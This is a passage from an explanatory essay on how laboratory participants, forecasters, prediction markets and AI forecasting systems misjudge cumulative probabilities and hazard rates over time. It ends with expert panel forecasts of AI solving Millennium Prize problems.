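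When risks are small, adding the chances for each period gives nearly the right chance of at least one occurrence, but using the one-period chance for the whole span can give an answer 26 or 44 times too low. The sum is the expected number of occurrences, which can be well above the chance of at least one when risks are larger. For example, six dice produce one six on average, but the chance of at least one six is only 66.5%.

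McCloy and colleagues explain the mistakes with the theory of mental models, which holds that people judge the chance of an event by imagining the possible cases, treating them as equally likely and working out the proportion in which the event occurs. If each dose of a drug has a one-in-three chance of causing harm, three doses give 27 equally likely sequences, 8 without harm and 19 with harm at least once. Most people cannot picture all 27 sequences, but they can follow 27 patients through the doses, of whom 18 are unharmed after the first dose, 12 after the second and 8 after the third.

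McCloy and colleagues wrote a short computer program that reproduces both the correct procedure and the mistakes. It multiplies the number of unharmed people by the risk, subtracts the result, and repeats this with the people who remain. With 1,000 people and a 20% risk, this leaves 800, 640 and then 512 unharmed. Subtracting the first round's 200 every time instead gives 800, 600 and 400, which is the mistake of adding the risks. If the program also fails to update the number of people, it gives 800 every time. The correct version is a hazard calculation, because each round's risk applies only to people the event has not yet reached.

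The theory implies that people should do better if the question directs them to the shrinking group of people not yet harmed. In the first experiment, 37 people at Trinity College Dublin worked step by step through three problems about infection, pregnancy and toxic fruit. About half answered questions about the people still unharmed after the previous step, and the rest answered questions about the whole original group. Those asked about the unharmed people got an average of 22.0 out of 24 estimates right, compared with 15.4 for the others. When asked how many people would suffer harm at least once, they averaged 2.1 right answers out of three, compared with 1.1 for the others.

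The experiment also compared frequencies with percentages, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had found that people solve some probability problems better when the numbers are frequencies. Some participants read that 30 out of every 100 people fell ill, and others read that the probability was 30%. Average scores, 18.3 with frequencies and 19.3 with percentages, did not differ reliably. Each combination of wording and question type had only nine or ten participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also had to answer in numbers of people, which may have given the percentage groups some of the benefit of frequencies.

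The second experiment gave 58 students only the fruit problem, stated in percentages, and asked how many people would fall ill for the first time with each portion. Of the 31 students whose questions focused on those still healthy, 18 gave the correct cumulative risk, compared with 7 of the other 27. Twelve of the 58 added the same number of illnesses for each portion, which overestimates the risk, and four left the total unchanged.

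Specialists can also misjudge cumulative probabilities. McCloy and colleagues discuss a game of Russian roulette with bullets in two of six chambers, in which a player who dies takes no further shots. They count 15 possible sequences of up to three shots, 7 of which end in death, and conclude that the chance of death is 7/15, or 47%. But those sequences are not equally likely, since death on the first shot alone has a chance of 1/3. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, the chance of death is still 19/27, or 70%, because stopping after the first occurrence does not change the chance that there is at least one.

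### Flood risk and the wording of probabilities

An average can hide the fact that some people guess too low and others too high. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) asked people about the chance of at least one flood over a long period. One group severely underestimated the risk and another moderately overestimated it. This split would appear if some people simply repeated the yearly chance and others added up the yearly chances. For a flood with a 1% yearly chance, the first group would answer 1% for a 30-year period and the second would answer 30%. If the groups were the same size, the average answer would be 15.5%, well below the correct 26%, even though half the participants guessed too high.

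*Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, by De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, describes an online survey in which people were randomly assigned to either judge the cumulative risk first or choose insurance first. People who underestimated the cumulative risk made riskier choices than those who overestimated it. Telling participants the risk for the whole period, instead of the yearly risk, improved their judgments and choices.

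Larger experiments confirmed the effect on choices. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) asked online participants to choose between a certain small loss, such as an insurance premium, and a 1% chance of a loss 100 times as large. Some participants saw the 1% chance, and others saw the 26% chance of at least one large loss in 30 rounds or years. Participants chose repeatedly and learned after each round whether the large loss had occurred. One in every 100 participants played for real money. The table gives the first-round results.

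| Setting | Participants | Chose the certain loss when shown 1% | Increase when shown 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, earnings carried over | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, floodplain residents | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |

The effect lasted over 15 rounds, but it was much smaller among people who lived with the risk. These results are also less direct evidence about judgment than De La Maza and colleagues' estimates. The risk in a single round was 1% for everyone, and the premium equaled the expected loss in that round. A person might choose insurance because 26% corrects an underestimate, or because it is a bigger number. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the size of the number had a large effect, though people reacted less to it when it covered a longer period.

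Describing a risk by its return period can also mislead people. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. In two experiments in *Expressing flood likelihood*, people who read the phrase tended to think that a flood was due if none had happened recently. A period without a flood does not change a known yearly chance, and it lowers an estimate made with Laplace's rule. A forecaster who expects an AI accident "once a decade" should not raise the estimate merely because nine years have passed without one.

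### The highest or lowest point of a path

Few experiments have directly tested how people judge the highest point of a random path or the largest of many draws. The closest evidence comes from financial products called barrier reverse convertibles. In a typical one, investors receive fixed interest and get their money back unless a stock's price falls below a barrier at some time during the year and ends the year below its starting price. In that case, they receive the stock instead. Judging this risk requires estimating the lowest point of the price, which is the same problem as estimating a running maximum with the signs reversed.

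Some structured financial products repay investors according to the worst performer among several stocks. Each added stock can only raise the risk, because it is one more that could hit a barrier. Kunz, Messner and Wallmeier (2017), in *Investors' risk perceptions of structured financial products with worst-of payout characteristics*, found that people thought a product safer when it added relatively safe stocks to a risky one. On average, investors who had bought such products raised their estimated chance of getting their cash back by 6 percentage points, and the other investors raised theirs by 14.

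The investors took some account of the number of stocks, since they correctly judged three risky stocks to be more dangerous than one. Kunz and colleagues compare their mistake to the belief that adding a healthy food to an unhealthy meal reduces its calories. People seem to average the stocks' risks when they should count each stock as another way for the event to happen.

Hanaki (2021), in *Risk misperceptions of structured financial products with worst-of payout characteristics revisited*, repeated the test with simulated stocks and a chance of real payment. The riskier stocks started at 100 and had a yearly standard deviation of 30%, and some products had a barrier at 70. One such stock has about a 26% chance of hitting the barrier within a year, according to the barrier formula corrected for daily prices. If two of them move independently, the chance that at least one hits it is about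 46%. Adding a stock with a standard deviation of 10% hardly changes this, because its own chance of hitting the barrier is less than 0.1%.

Hanaki's 63 students invested more in products based on two risky stocks and one safe one than in their least favored single-stock product, even though the three-stock products paid the same interest and were riskier. Sixty-four financial analysts showed no significant bias. *Why Do Investors Buy Bad Financial Products?* (Rieger, 2012), an earlier experiment, also found that errors in estimating probabilities made barrier products look more attractive than they were. The stock-index forecast discussed under first-passage models erred in the same direction, but investment choices also depend on taste for risk, so none of these results reliably measures the size of the error.

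People's judgments of extreme values also depend on whether they are asked for a value or a probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 unknown quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each, participants named a value so high or so low that they saw only a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond it, but the truth lay beyond it 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical values and estimated the chance of the truth lying beyond each one. They gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

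The first group expected too few extreme results and the second too many. If this carries over to AI benchmarks, forecasters who estimate the score that has a 10% chance of being exceeded will tend to set it too low, and those who estimate the probability of passing a distant threshold, as traders on the Arena contracts do, will tend to set it too high. However, participants in the experiment estimated fixed facts and did not have to think about a path or a maximum.

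Overconfidence about single quantities leads to larger errors when people estimate the chance that at least one of many will fall outside its expected range. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that people had given a 98% chance of containing them. Someone this overconfident who gave such ranges for ten independent quantities would expect an 18% chance that at least one true value would fall outside its range, but the actual chance would be 97%.

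### How often a calibrated forecast reaches 90%

A forecast that changes over time is itself a random path, and people often find its high points surprising. When an event that forecasters once rated at 90% doesn't happen, the forecast looks like a blunder. To judge whether it was one, we need to know how often a well-calibrated forecast reaches that level.

Suppose a forecast starts at p, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches a higher level a. Imagine freezing the forecast the first time it reaches a, or at the deadline if it never does. The earlier rule that today's forecast equals the average of the possible later ones also holds for these frozen values, so they average p. In a share q of cases the frozen value is at least a, and in the remaining cases it is at least zero. Therefore p ≥ qa, and

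q ≤ p/a.

If the forecast never jumps, q equals p/a exactly. Each path then either freezes at a or ends at zero, since a forecast that ended at 1 would have passed a on the way.

Of the forecasts that reach exactly a, a share 1 − a turn out wrong. The chance of reaching a and then failing is therefore (p/a)(1 − a). Dividing by 1 − p, the chance that the event fails at all, gives the main formula in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* by Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026):

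P(forecast reached a | event did not happen) = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − a)/a].

| Starting forecast | Chance of ever reaching 90% | Share of failed events whose forecast had reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 56% | 11% |
| 80% | 89% | 44% |

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner find that when two teams compete and neither starts with more than a 90% chance of winning, in one game out of nine the eventual loser will have had a 90% chance at some point.

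They compared this benchmark with the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published during American football and basketball games from 2018 to 2024. In 1,832 football games, peaks high enough to be expected only 10% of the time occurred 8.6% of the time, and the overall test found no significant excess of high peaks. In 8,261 basketball games, such peaks occurred 13.1% of the time, and the excess was significant. The basketball forecasts may have overreacted to events in the game, but flaws in the published data could also explain the excess. The test evaluates ESPN's published probabilities rather than people's intuitions about them.

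For unscheduled events, the forecast often jumps. In the earlier example with a 2% monthly chance, the one-year forecast starts at 21.5% and passes 90% only when the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. This occurs in 21.5% of cases, below the limit of 23.9%, and the forecast is never wrong afterwards. In general, the chance of reaching a is at most p/a, and it is at least p because the forecast always reaches a if the event happens. Forecasts that reach 90% for an event that then doesn't happen should therefore be rarer for sudden accidents than for events that build up gradually, such as a company's preparations to release a model.

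The limit can also be used to check forecasts before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster rates each of 100 events at 5%. If the forecasts are calibrated, on average no more than about 17 should ever rise to 30%. If 40 do, either the starting forecasts were too low or the forecaster overreacts to news. However, one piece of news can move many AI forecasts at once, so 100 related questions provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated ones.

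### From experiments to expert forecasters

The marble bets and flood questions give participants the probability for each draw or year, which is the kind of number a forecaster most needs. Someone forecasting whether an AI agent will cause a serious accident this year has no agreed monthly chance to start from. If the monthly chance is 1%, the probability for the year is 11%, and if it is 4%, the probability is 39%. Adding the monthly chances instead of compounding them only raises these answers to 12% and 48%. For a forecaster with a calculator, uncertainty about the monthly chance therefore matters much more than the arithmetic that Doyle's participants got wrong.

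When no rate is stated, there is also less reason to expect a bias in one direction. Anchoring should produce an underestimate when people start from the chance in a single try. But people asked about a whole year may start from the market price, a colleague's forecast or a 50% chance, and starting from 50% would push up a forecast for an unlikely event.

A forecast below the textbook answer of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is not always a mistake either. That formula requires a known, constant chance and independent tries. McCloy and colleagues limited their experiments to such cases because dependence complicates the problem. When the rate is uncertain or events cluster, the correct probability is lower than the formula gives for the average rate, as earlier examples showed.

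Expertise helps, but there is little evidence on how much. Hanaki's analysts avoided an error that students made, while the experienced investors in Kunz and colleagues' survey made the same error to a lesser degree. Tversky and Kahneman thought that statistical training prevents elementary errors, but that trained people can still make similar ones in less obvious problems. None of these experiments tested professional forecasters on questions about AI.

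Of the mistakes people make in the laboratory, failing to adjust for the length of the time window is the most likely to appear in real forecasts, because people can make it without being given a rate. Someone who gives an accident a 10% chance of happening within a month, and the same chance within a year, is repeating a one-period probability, as some of Doyle's participants did. Researchers can detect this mistake by comparing a forecaster's answers for different windows, even when nobody knows the true hazard.

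## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Tournaments and prediction markets provide thousands of forecasts of real events, made without a stated rate, which laboratory studies lack. In the largest comparison, from Metaculus, people overestimated the chance of a first occurrence, whereas participants in the marble bets underestimated it. How a forecaster treats the deadline may explain part of the difference.

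### Sensitivity to the deadline

In the early 2010s the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues describe the winning strategy in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Each year they moved the most accurate participants into elite teams and called the members superforecasters.

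Mellers also tested whether forecasters account for the length of the window. In early 2012, some forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and a separate group estimated the chance that it would fall within six. The last column of the table shows the six-month answer that would follow from the three-month answer if the hazard were constant.

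| Group | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the length of the window would make little difference to people's forecasts. He expected people to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's survival and report the balance as a probability, even though those arguments don't refer to the length of the window. The ordinary forecasters' averages imply that a regime that survived the first three months would have a 1.7% chance of falling in the next three. The superforecasters' averages imply a 10.6% chance, modestly below their 15% for the first three months, and uncertainty about the hazard could justify that drop.

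The Syria result is unusually extreme. On Mellers's other questions, ordinary forecasters adjusted their forecasts for the length of the time window, but too little. In a master class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock mentions the same difficulty with forecasts of whether Assad would fall within six months versus twelve.

A forecaster who ignores the length of the time window and answers 40% for every window will be too high for short windows and too low for long ones. Whether a set of forecasts looks too high or too low on average therefore depends on how long its questions' windows are.

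### Scheduled and unscheduled events on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. Of these, 775 were about scheduled events, and 798 were about unscheduled events and could resolve early only if the event happened. They set aside 197 questions that could resolve early only as no, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, and 235 that were ambiguous.

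They then measured the calibration of 202 active forecasters who had each made predictions about at least 40 events of each kind. When these forecasters gave a probability of 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events 17.1% of the time.

Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's record on unscheduled events with the same person's record on scheduled ones, because different people might have chosen to answer the two kinds of question. For each person, they fitted a straight line relating stated probability to observed frequency, allowed the line to differ between the two kinds of event, and averaged the results.

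The two groups also covered different topics. Elections accounted for 25% of predictions about scheduled events and 3% of those about unscheduled ones, while technology accounted for 3% and 11%, respectively. Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate the chance that a question would concern an unscheduled event, then gave more weight to predictions that were unusual for their topic. This gives the two groups a similar mix of topics. For example, if questions on a topic have a 10% chance of concerning an unscheduled event, each prediction about such an event counts ten times and each of the others counts 1.1 times.

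With both adjustments, the average lines are

scheduled: frequency = −0.051 + 1.067 × forecast

unscheduled: frequency = −0.041 + 0.938 × forecast.

Solving for the forecast shows what an average forecaster would say about events that happen with a given frequency.

| Actual frequency | Forecast if scheduled | Forecast if unscheduled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
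| 70% | 70% | 79% |

Hoga and Lehmann conclude that their adjustments barely affect the result, which is true of high forecasts. But at a forecast of 25%, the gap between the two frequencies falls from 5.2 points in their unadjusted regression to 2.3 points when they compare each person with themselves. The evidence for a special problem with unscheduled events is therefore much weaker for unlikely events, which include most serious AI incidents, than for likely ones. Only 2% to 3% of the predictions were about AI.

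### The incentive to forecast early events

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to forecasters' impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so a forecaster who correctly gives an unscheduled event a high probability gets the points soon after it happens, while one who correctly gives it a low probability has to wait for the deadline.

In their example, Alice has beaten Bob in the first game of a best-of-three series. Alice can win the series in game two or three, but Bob can win it only in game three. A forecaster states a probability G that Alice will win the series and receives a penalty of (1 − G)² if she does and G² if Bob wins. This penalty is the Brier score, and a patient forecaster minimizes its expected value by stating the true probability.

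Let p be the probability that Alice wins the series and a the probability that Alice does so in game two. Suppose the forecaster cares 1 + r times as much about a penalty after game two as about one after game three. The expected penalty, weighted in this way, is

(p + ra)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G².

Setting its derivative to zero gives (p + ra)(1 − G) = (1 − p)G, and therefore

G = (p + ra)/(1 + ra).

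If the players are evenly matched, a is 50% and p is 75%. With r = 0.2, the forecaster does best by stating 77.3%. If the question is instead whether Bob will win, the same forecaster should state 22.7%, below the true 25%. In general, impatience multiplies the stated odds of the event by 1 + ra/p. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses leads to the same formula.

A forecaster who gives a whole distribution of dates has the same incentive. Suppose the event is equally likely at any time in the window, and the forecaster values points received at the end of the window at 37% of the value of points received immediately. Under the usual score for such distributions, the forecaster does best by putting 62% of the probability in the first half of the window instead of 50%.

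### Impatience or misjudgment

Ordinary impatience is too weak to explain the gap. In the within-person comparison, early points would have to be worth 15% more than late ones to explain the gap at a forecast of 25%, and 53% more at a forecast of 75%. Half of the forecasts covered 118 days or less, and someone who discounts the future at 10% a year would value points only 3% more if they arrived 118 days sooner. To explain the gap, forecasters would have to value points today 1.5 to 3.7 times as much as points in a year. People may well be that impatient about points they cannot spend, but nobody has measured it.

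Hoga and Lehmann draw the opposite conclusion from the short horizons. If impatience is the cause, the distortion should grow with the waiting time, so forecasts for 2035 or 2040 should be more distorted than those in their data. They also expect that many forecasters prefer to be honest or don't notice the incentive, which would reduce the distortion.

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they cannot distinguish impatience from a cognitive bias that affects only unscheduled events. They argue against such a bias using the 197 questions that could resolve early only as no. Impatience should make forecasts on those questions too low, and on average they were lower than forecasts for scheduled events, although the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about sports. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse when a question asks about the opposite outcome.

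But some biases would reverse. The argument works against a habit of giving high numbers to every question, though not against a tendency to overestimate change. Someone who gives a 25% chance to an event whose true chance is 17% will, if consistent, give a 75% chance that it won't happen, which is too low.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters neglect the window. This would make forecasts too high for short windows, and most of the windows in these data were short. It would not affect questions about what will be true on a fixed day, because they have no window. For windows of several years, neglect of the window should produce underestimates, whereas impatience should produce larger overestimates.

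One comparison offers weak evidence for impatience. At a forecast of 75%, Hoga and Lehmann found a gap of 8.4 points when they kept only each person's first forecast on a question, compared with 6.2 points for last forecasts, which had less time to run. However, forecasters also have more information by the time of their last forecast, which could explain the difference. Hoga and Lehmann recommend a controlled experiment, which could settle the matter. Researchers could give everyone the same unscheduled questions and randomly assign them to receive points either when the event happens or at the deadline.

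Organizers can remove the incentive without knowing its size by paying everyone at the deadline, even if the event happens earlier. Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best option in most fields. They also discuss raising later rewards to offset impatience, which requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate, and correcting the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing how much people distort them. None of these methods affects informal rewards. Commentators still become famous on the day an AI disaster they predicted happens, and there is no such day for those who predict that nothing will happen.

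### Questions that resolve early

Censoring can hide an overestimate of this kind, because questions about unscheduled events can resolve yes early but usually cannot resolve no early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Until all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low when compared with only the events that had resolved.

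Earthquake forecasts show the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Scoring only the earthquakes that have happened will make it look as if the survey underestimated the risk, because areas that have no large earthquake cannot count in its favor until 2038.

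Lehmann measured the effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after the data were collected in August 2024, but including them raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. One would expect a shift of about this size, because all 35 events had happened. Adding 35 yes resolutions to about 1,980 questions, 28% of which had resolved yes, raises the overall share by 1.2 points. Lehmann's figure differs from this simple calculation in giving more weight to questions with more forecasts.

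The remedy is to include a question only if its deadline has passed, even though this discards some questions whose answers are known. Metaculus makes this correction in its public track record. For long-range questions, Lehmann recommends collecting a probability for each year, so researchers can score the early years without waiting for the last one.

Long deadlines are common in forecasts of AI milestones, so the uncorrected bias could be far larger there than 1.47 points. The bias is also in the opposite direction to the pattern Hoga and Lehmann found. In a dataset with many open questions, forecasts that are too high can look accurate.

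### Reading a hazard curve from prices

A deadline ladder gives an average hazard for each interval, calculated as for the RE-Bench forecast. On February 21, 2026, the prices in the ladder on a US strike on Iran were 0.20 for a strike by February 28, 0.63 by March 31 and 0.75 by December 31. Subtracting each price from 1 gives the chance of no strike by that deadline.

| Interval | Days | Chance of no strike, start to end | Cumulative hazard | Hazard per day |
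|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 21 to 28 | 8 | 1.00 to 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.028 |
| March | 31 | 0.80 to 0.37 | 0.771 | 0.025 |
| April to December | 275 | 0.37 to 0.25 | 0.392 | 0.0014 |

The hazard was almost flat until the end of March and then fell to about a seventeenth of its earlier level. Traders may have expected April to be calmer, or they may have been unsure whether the United States intended to strike at all, in which case a March without a strike would have been evidence that it did not. The prices implied a 32% chance of a strike by December if none had come by the end of March.

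The curve also gives probabilities for dates without a contract. If the hazard is constant within each interval, the chance of a strike in the next seven days was 1 − 0.80^(7/8), or 17.7%, and the chance of one by March 15 was 45%. Small price errors affect the hazards more than the probabilities. If the December contract had traded at 0.77 instead of 0.75, the hazard for April to December would have been 21% higher.

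Fan and colleagues use such curves to score a ladder of deadlines as one forecast. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the prices gave to the interval in which the event happened, and they split it into one part for whether the event happens and another for when. The strike came on February 28, in an interval to which the three prices above gave a probability of 0.20, so the score is log₂ 0.20, or −2.3 bits. The part for whether a strike happens is log₂ 0.75, or −0.4 bits, and the part for when is log₂(0.20/0.75), or −1.9 bits. Traders thought a strike was likely but put most of that probability on other intervals.

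This was typical of the 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. Prices gave 0.25 bits per day more information about whether the event would happen than a forecast based on how often such events happen. They gave only 0.04 bits more about when it would happen than a constant daily hazard with the same total probability, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. A Weibull curve fitted to the timing of other events did worse than the constant hazard, so the constant hazard is a reasonable default when a forecaster has nothing better.

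One day before the first report of an unscheduled geopolitical event, the most traded contract in the same study stood at 0.50 or higher in only 56% of cases, compared with 100% for scheduled central-bank decisions. The 56% shows that the geopolitical events were hard to predict, but not that prices were too low, because the sample contains only events that happened. If 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening and trade at 0.20, the prices are perfectly calibrated. About 20 of the events will still happen, and none of those will have traded at 0.50 or higher.

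Fan and colleagues tested short-term warnings, counting a probability of at least 0.50 as a warning that an event would happen within seven days. Warnings based on the whole ladder of contracts were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the single contract with the nearest suitable deadline. But the ladder gave fewer warnings and caught 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract.

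### Delayed settlement and long deadlines

Prices for distant deadlines reflect the waiting time as well as traders' beliefs. A trader's money is tied up until the market pays out, so the trader will pay less than a dollar for a certain dollar next year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks as the waiting time grows. They cite a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which shares that paid a dollar if he did not traded at about 96 cents for months.

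On Polymarket, a yes share and a no share are together worth a dollar because traders can exchange the pair for one. If a no share trades at 96 cents, a yes share must trade at about 4 cents. In a market on whether the Second Coming will occur, the discount on a near-certain no therefore looks like a 4% chance of yes.

If the true hazard is λ per year and traders require a return of r per year, a "no" contract with a deadline t years away is priced at exp(−λt) × exp(−rt). Reading this price as a survival probability gives a hazard of λ + r. Gebele and Matthes estimate average required returns of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how they identify the contracts that traders regard as certain. At 4.4%, an AI disaster with a true hazard of 0.01 per year would appear to have a hazard of 0.053. A one-year "yes" contract would trade at 5 cents instead of 1 cent, and a three-year contract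 at 15 cents instead of 3.

The problem is minor for likely events with near deadlines. The same return adds 0.0001 per day to the Iran hazards, which is 8% of the hazard for April to December and less than 1% of the hazards for earlier periods.

Gebele and Matthes tested the explanation on 4,273 Polymarket markets with one side priced at 90 cents or more. Relative to price, those sides' win rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for each additional 100 days left until settlement. After they corrected the prices for the discount, the increase was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.2 points, depending on which of three estimates of the required return they used, a reduction of 48% to 88%. Some of the discount may reflect real doubt about the outcome, in which case the true required returns are lower than these estimates.

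The discount also depends on the platform. Kalshi pays interest on the money traders have tied up, and near-certain contracts there stay closer to a dollar. Polymarket now pays 4% a year on some long-dated markets. Contracts on the same unlikely event can therefore have different prices on two platforms even if traders on both agree about its probability.

### Hazard rates estimated from past markets

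A forecaster might instead want a typical hazard from similar past markets. For Polymarket questions about military, corporate and regulatory events, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* gives a hazard of 0.081 per day (a half-life of 8.6 days) for 33 markets up to October 2024 and 0.042 per day (16.4 days) for 57 later ones. An earlier paper in the same series, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), gives a half-life of 2.9 days for military and geopolitical events, based on nine markets.

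These numbers cannot be used as forecasts, because the samples contain only markets that resolved yes. The estimate is 1 divided by the average waiting time among events that happened, so it ignores the time that passed without an event in the other markets. Suppose 100 markets each run for 100 days with a true hazard of 0.002 per day. About 18 events happen, after 48 days on average, and the method gives a hazard of 0.021 per day, about ten times the true value. The correct estimate divides the 18 events by the total number of days the 100 markets were open without an event, about 9,060, which gives 0.002.

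The half-life estimates describe how quickly events came when they did happen, not how likely they were to happen. That is enough for *ForesightFlow*, because its measure of information leaks covers only events that happened. As a forecast, a half-life of 2.9 days would imply a 99.9% chance that any such event happens within 30 days, but 74% of the yes-or-no markets that Polymarket has settled resolved no.

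Taken together, the later 57 markets fit a Weibull curve much better than a constant hazard. But for the 22 formal regulatory decisions, the only category large enough to test separately, a constant hazard fits better. The pooled data may therefore depart from a constant hazard because they combine fast and slow kinds of event.

### Whether AI forecasters are coherent

AI systems now make many of these forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. AI progress is an exception, and both humans and AI systems have tended to underestimate its speed.

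A forecasting system can be accurate on separate questions and still give inconsistent answers. It usually answers each question without seeing its answers to related ones, so it can assign a lower probability to an event happening by a later deadline than by an earlier one. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on chains of events in which each event implies the next. Such chains include successive deadlines for the same event and thresholds such as winning an election by at least 5% or by at least 1%.

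The forecaster often broke the required order. The average violation between neighboring events was 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. The forecaster did much worse with opposites, where its probabilities that an event would and would not happen typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Yuan and colleagues also mention older tests in which language models predicted that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible for a running maximum.

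The earlier study *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found less of a problem, with most models scoring very well on the same kind of ordering. It checked outcomes within a single forecasting event, and a model can keep outcomes in order more easily when it considers them together than when it answers separate questions.

To fix the inconsistencies, Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller language model to read the forecaster's probabilities and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise them together. This reduced the ordering violations by 83% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but reduced the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model that reconciled the forecasts without special training also removed every violation, but it made the forecasts 4% less accurate. Consistency is therefore easy to impose, but it improves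 accuracy much more when the revision takes into account why the original answers differed.

These results cover nested events in general and do not give an error rate for deadlines. Correct order is also a weak requirement, since the ordinary forecasters' answers about Syria, 40% and 41%, satisfy it. A stricter check would be to calculate the hazard in each interval and ask the forecaster to justify any sharp change, such as the drop from a 40% chance in the first three months to 1.7% in the next three. The forecaster would then have to judge a conditional probability, the chance of the event in a later period if it has not happened earlier. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test.

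## How forecasts of AI milestones turned out

Few of the Metaculus predictions that Hoga and Lehmann studied were about AI, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is devoted to the subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys. Several of the panel's forecasts have already turned out much too low, most strikingly one about some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

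### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven math problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another of the problems or substantially assist in solving one. The median estimates of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

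We can convert these answers into hazards if we assume that everyone answered on September 1, 2025, that each deadline is the last day of the year, and that the hazard is constant between deadlines.

| Period | Years | Chance of no solution, start to end | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to 2027 | 2.3 | 1.00 to 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.039 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 10 | 0.80 to 0.40 | 0.069 |

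The hazard averages about 4% a year until the end of 2030 and 7% a year after that. The cumulative probability reaches 50% in late 2037.

These hazards may not match any one expert's beliefs, because the median for each date can come from a different person. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% for 2030 and, in the same order, 60%, 30% and 81% for 2040. The medians are 20% and 60%, as in the survey, which implies a hazard of 0.069 per year in the 2030s. But the experts' own hazards are 0.081, 0.013 and 0.097 per year.

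A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

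### A superforecaster's reasoning

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains his forecast on this question. He starts with the wording, under which AI assistance counts if five expert mathematicians would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

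The two-year rule left little chance of a yes by the earliest deadline, the end of 2027. Someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to accept it as soon as the two years were over. Mayland gave this a 2% chance. For the Poincaré conjecture, the institute's decision came seven years after publication.

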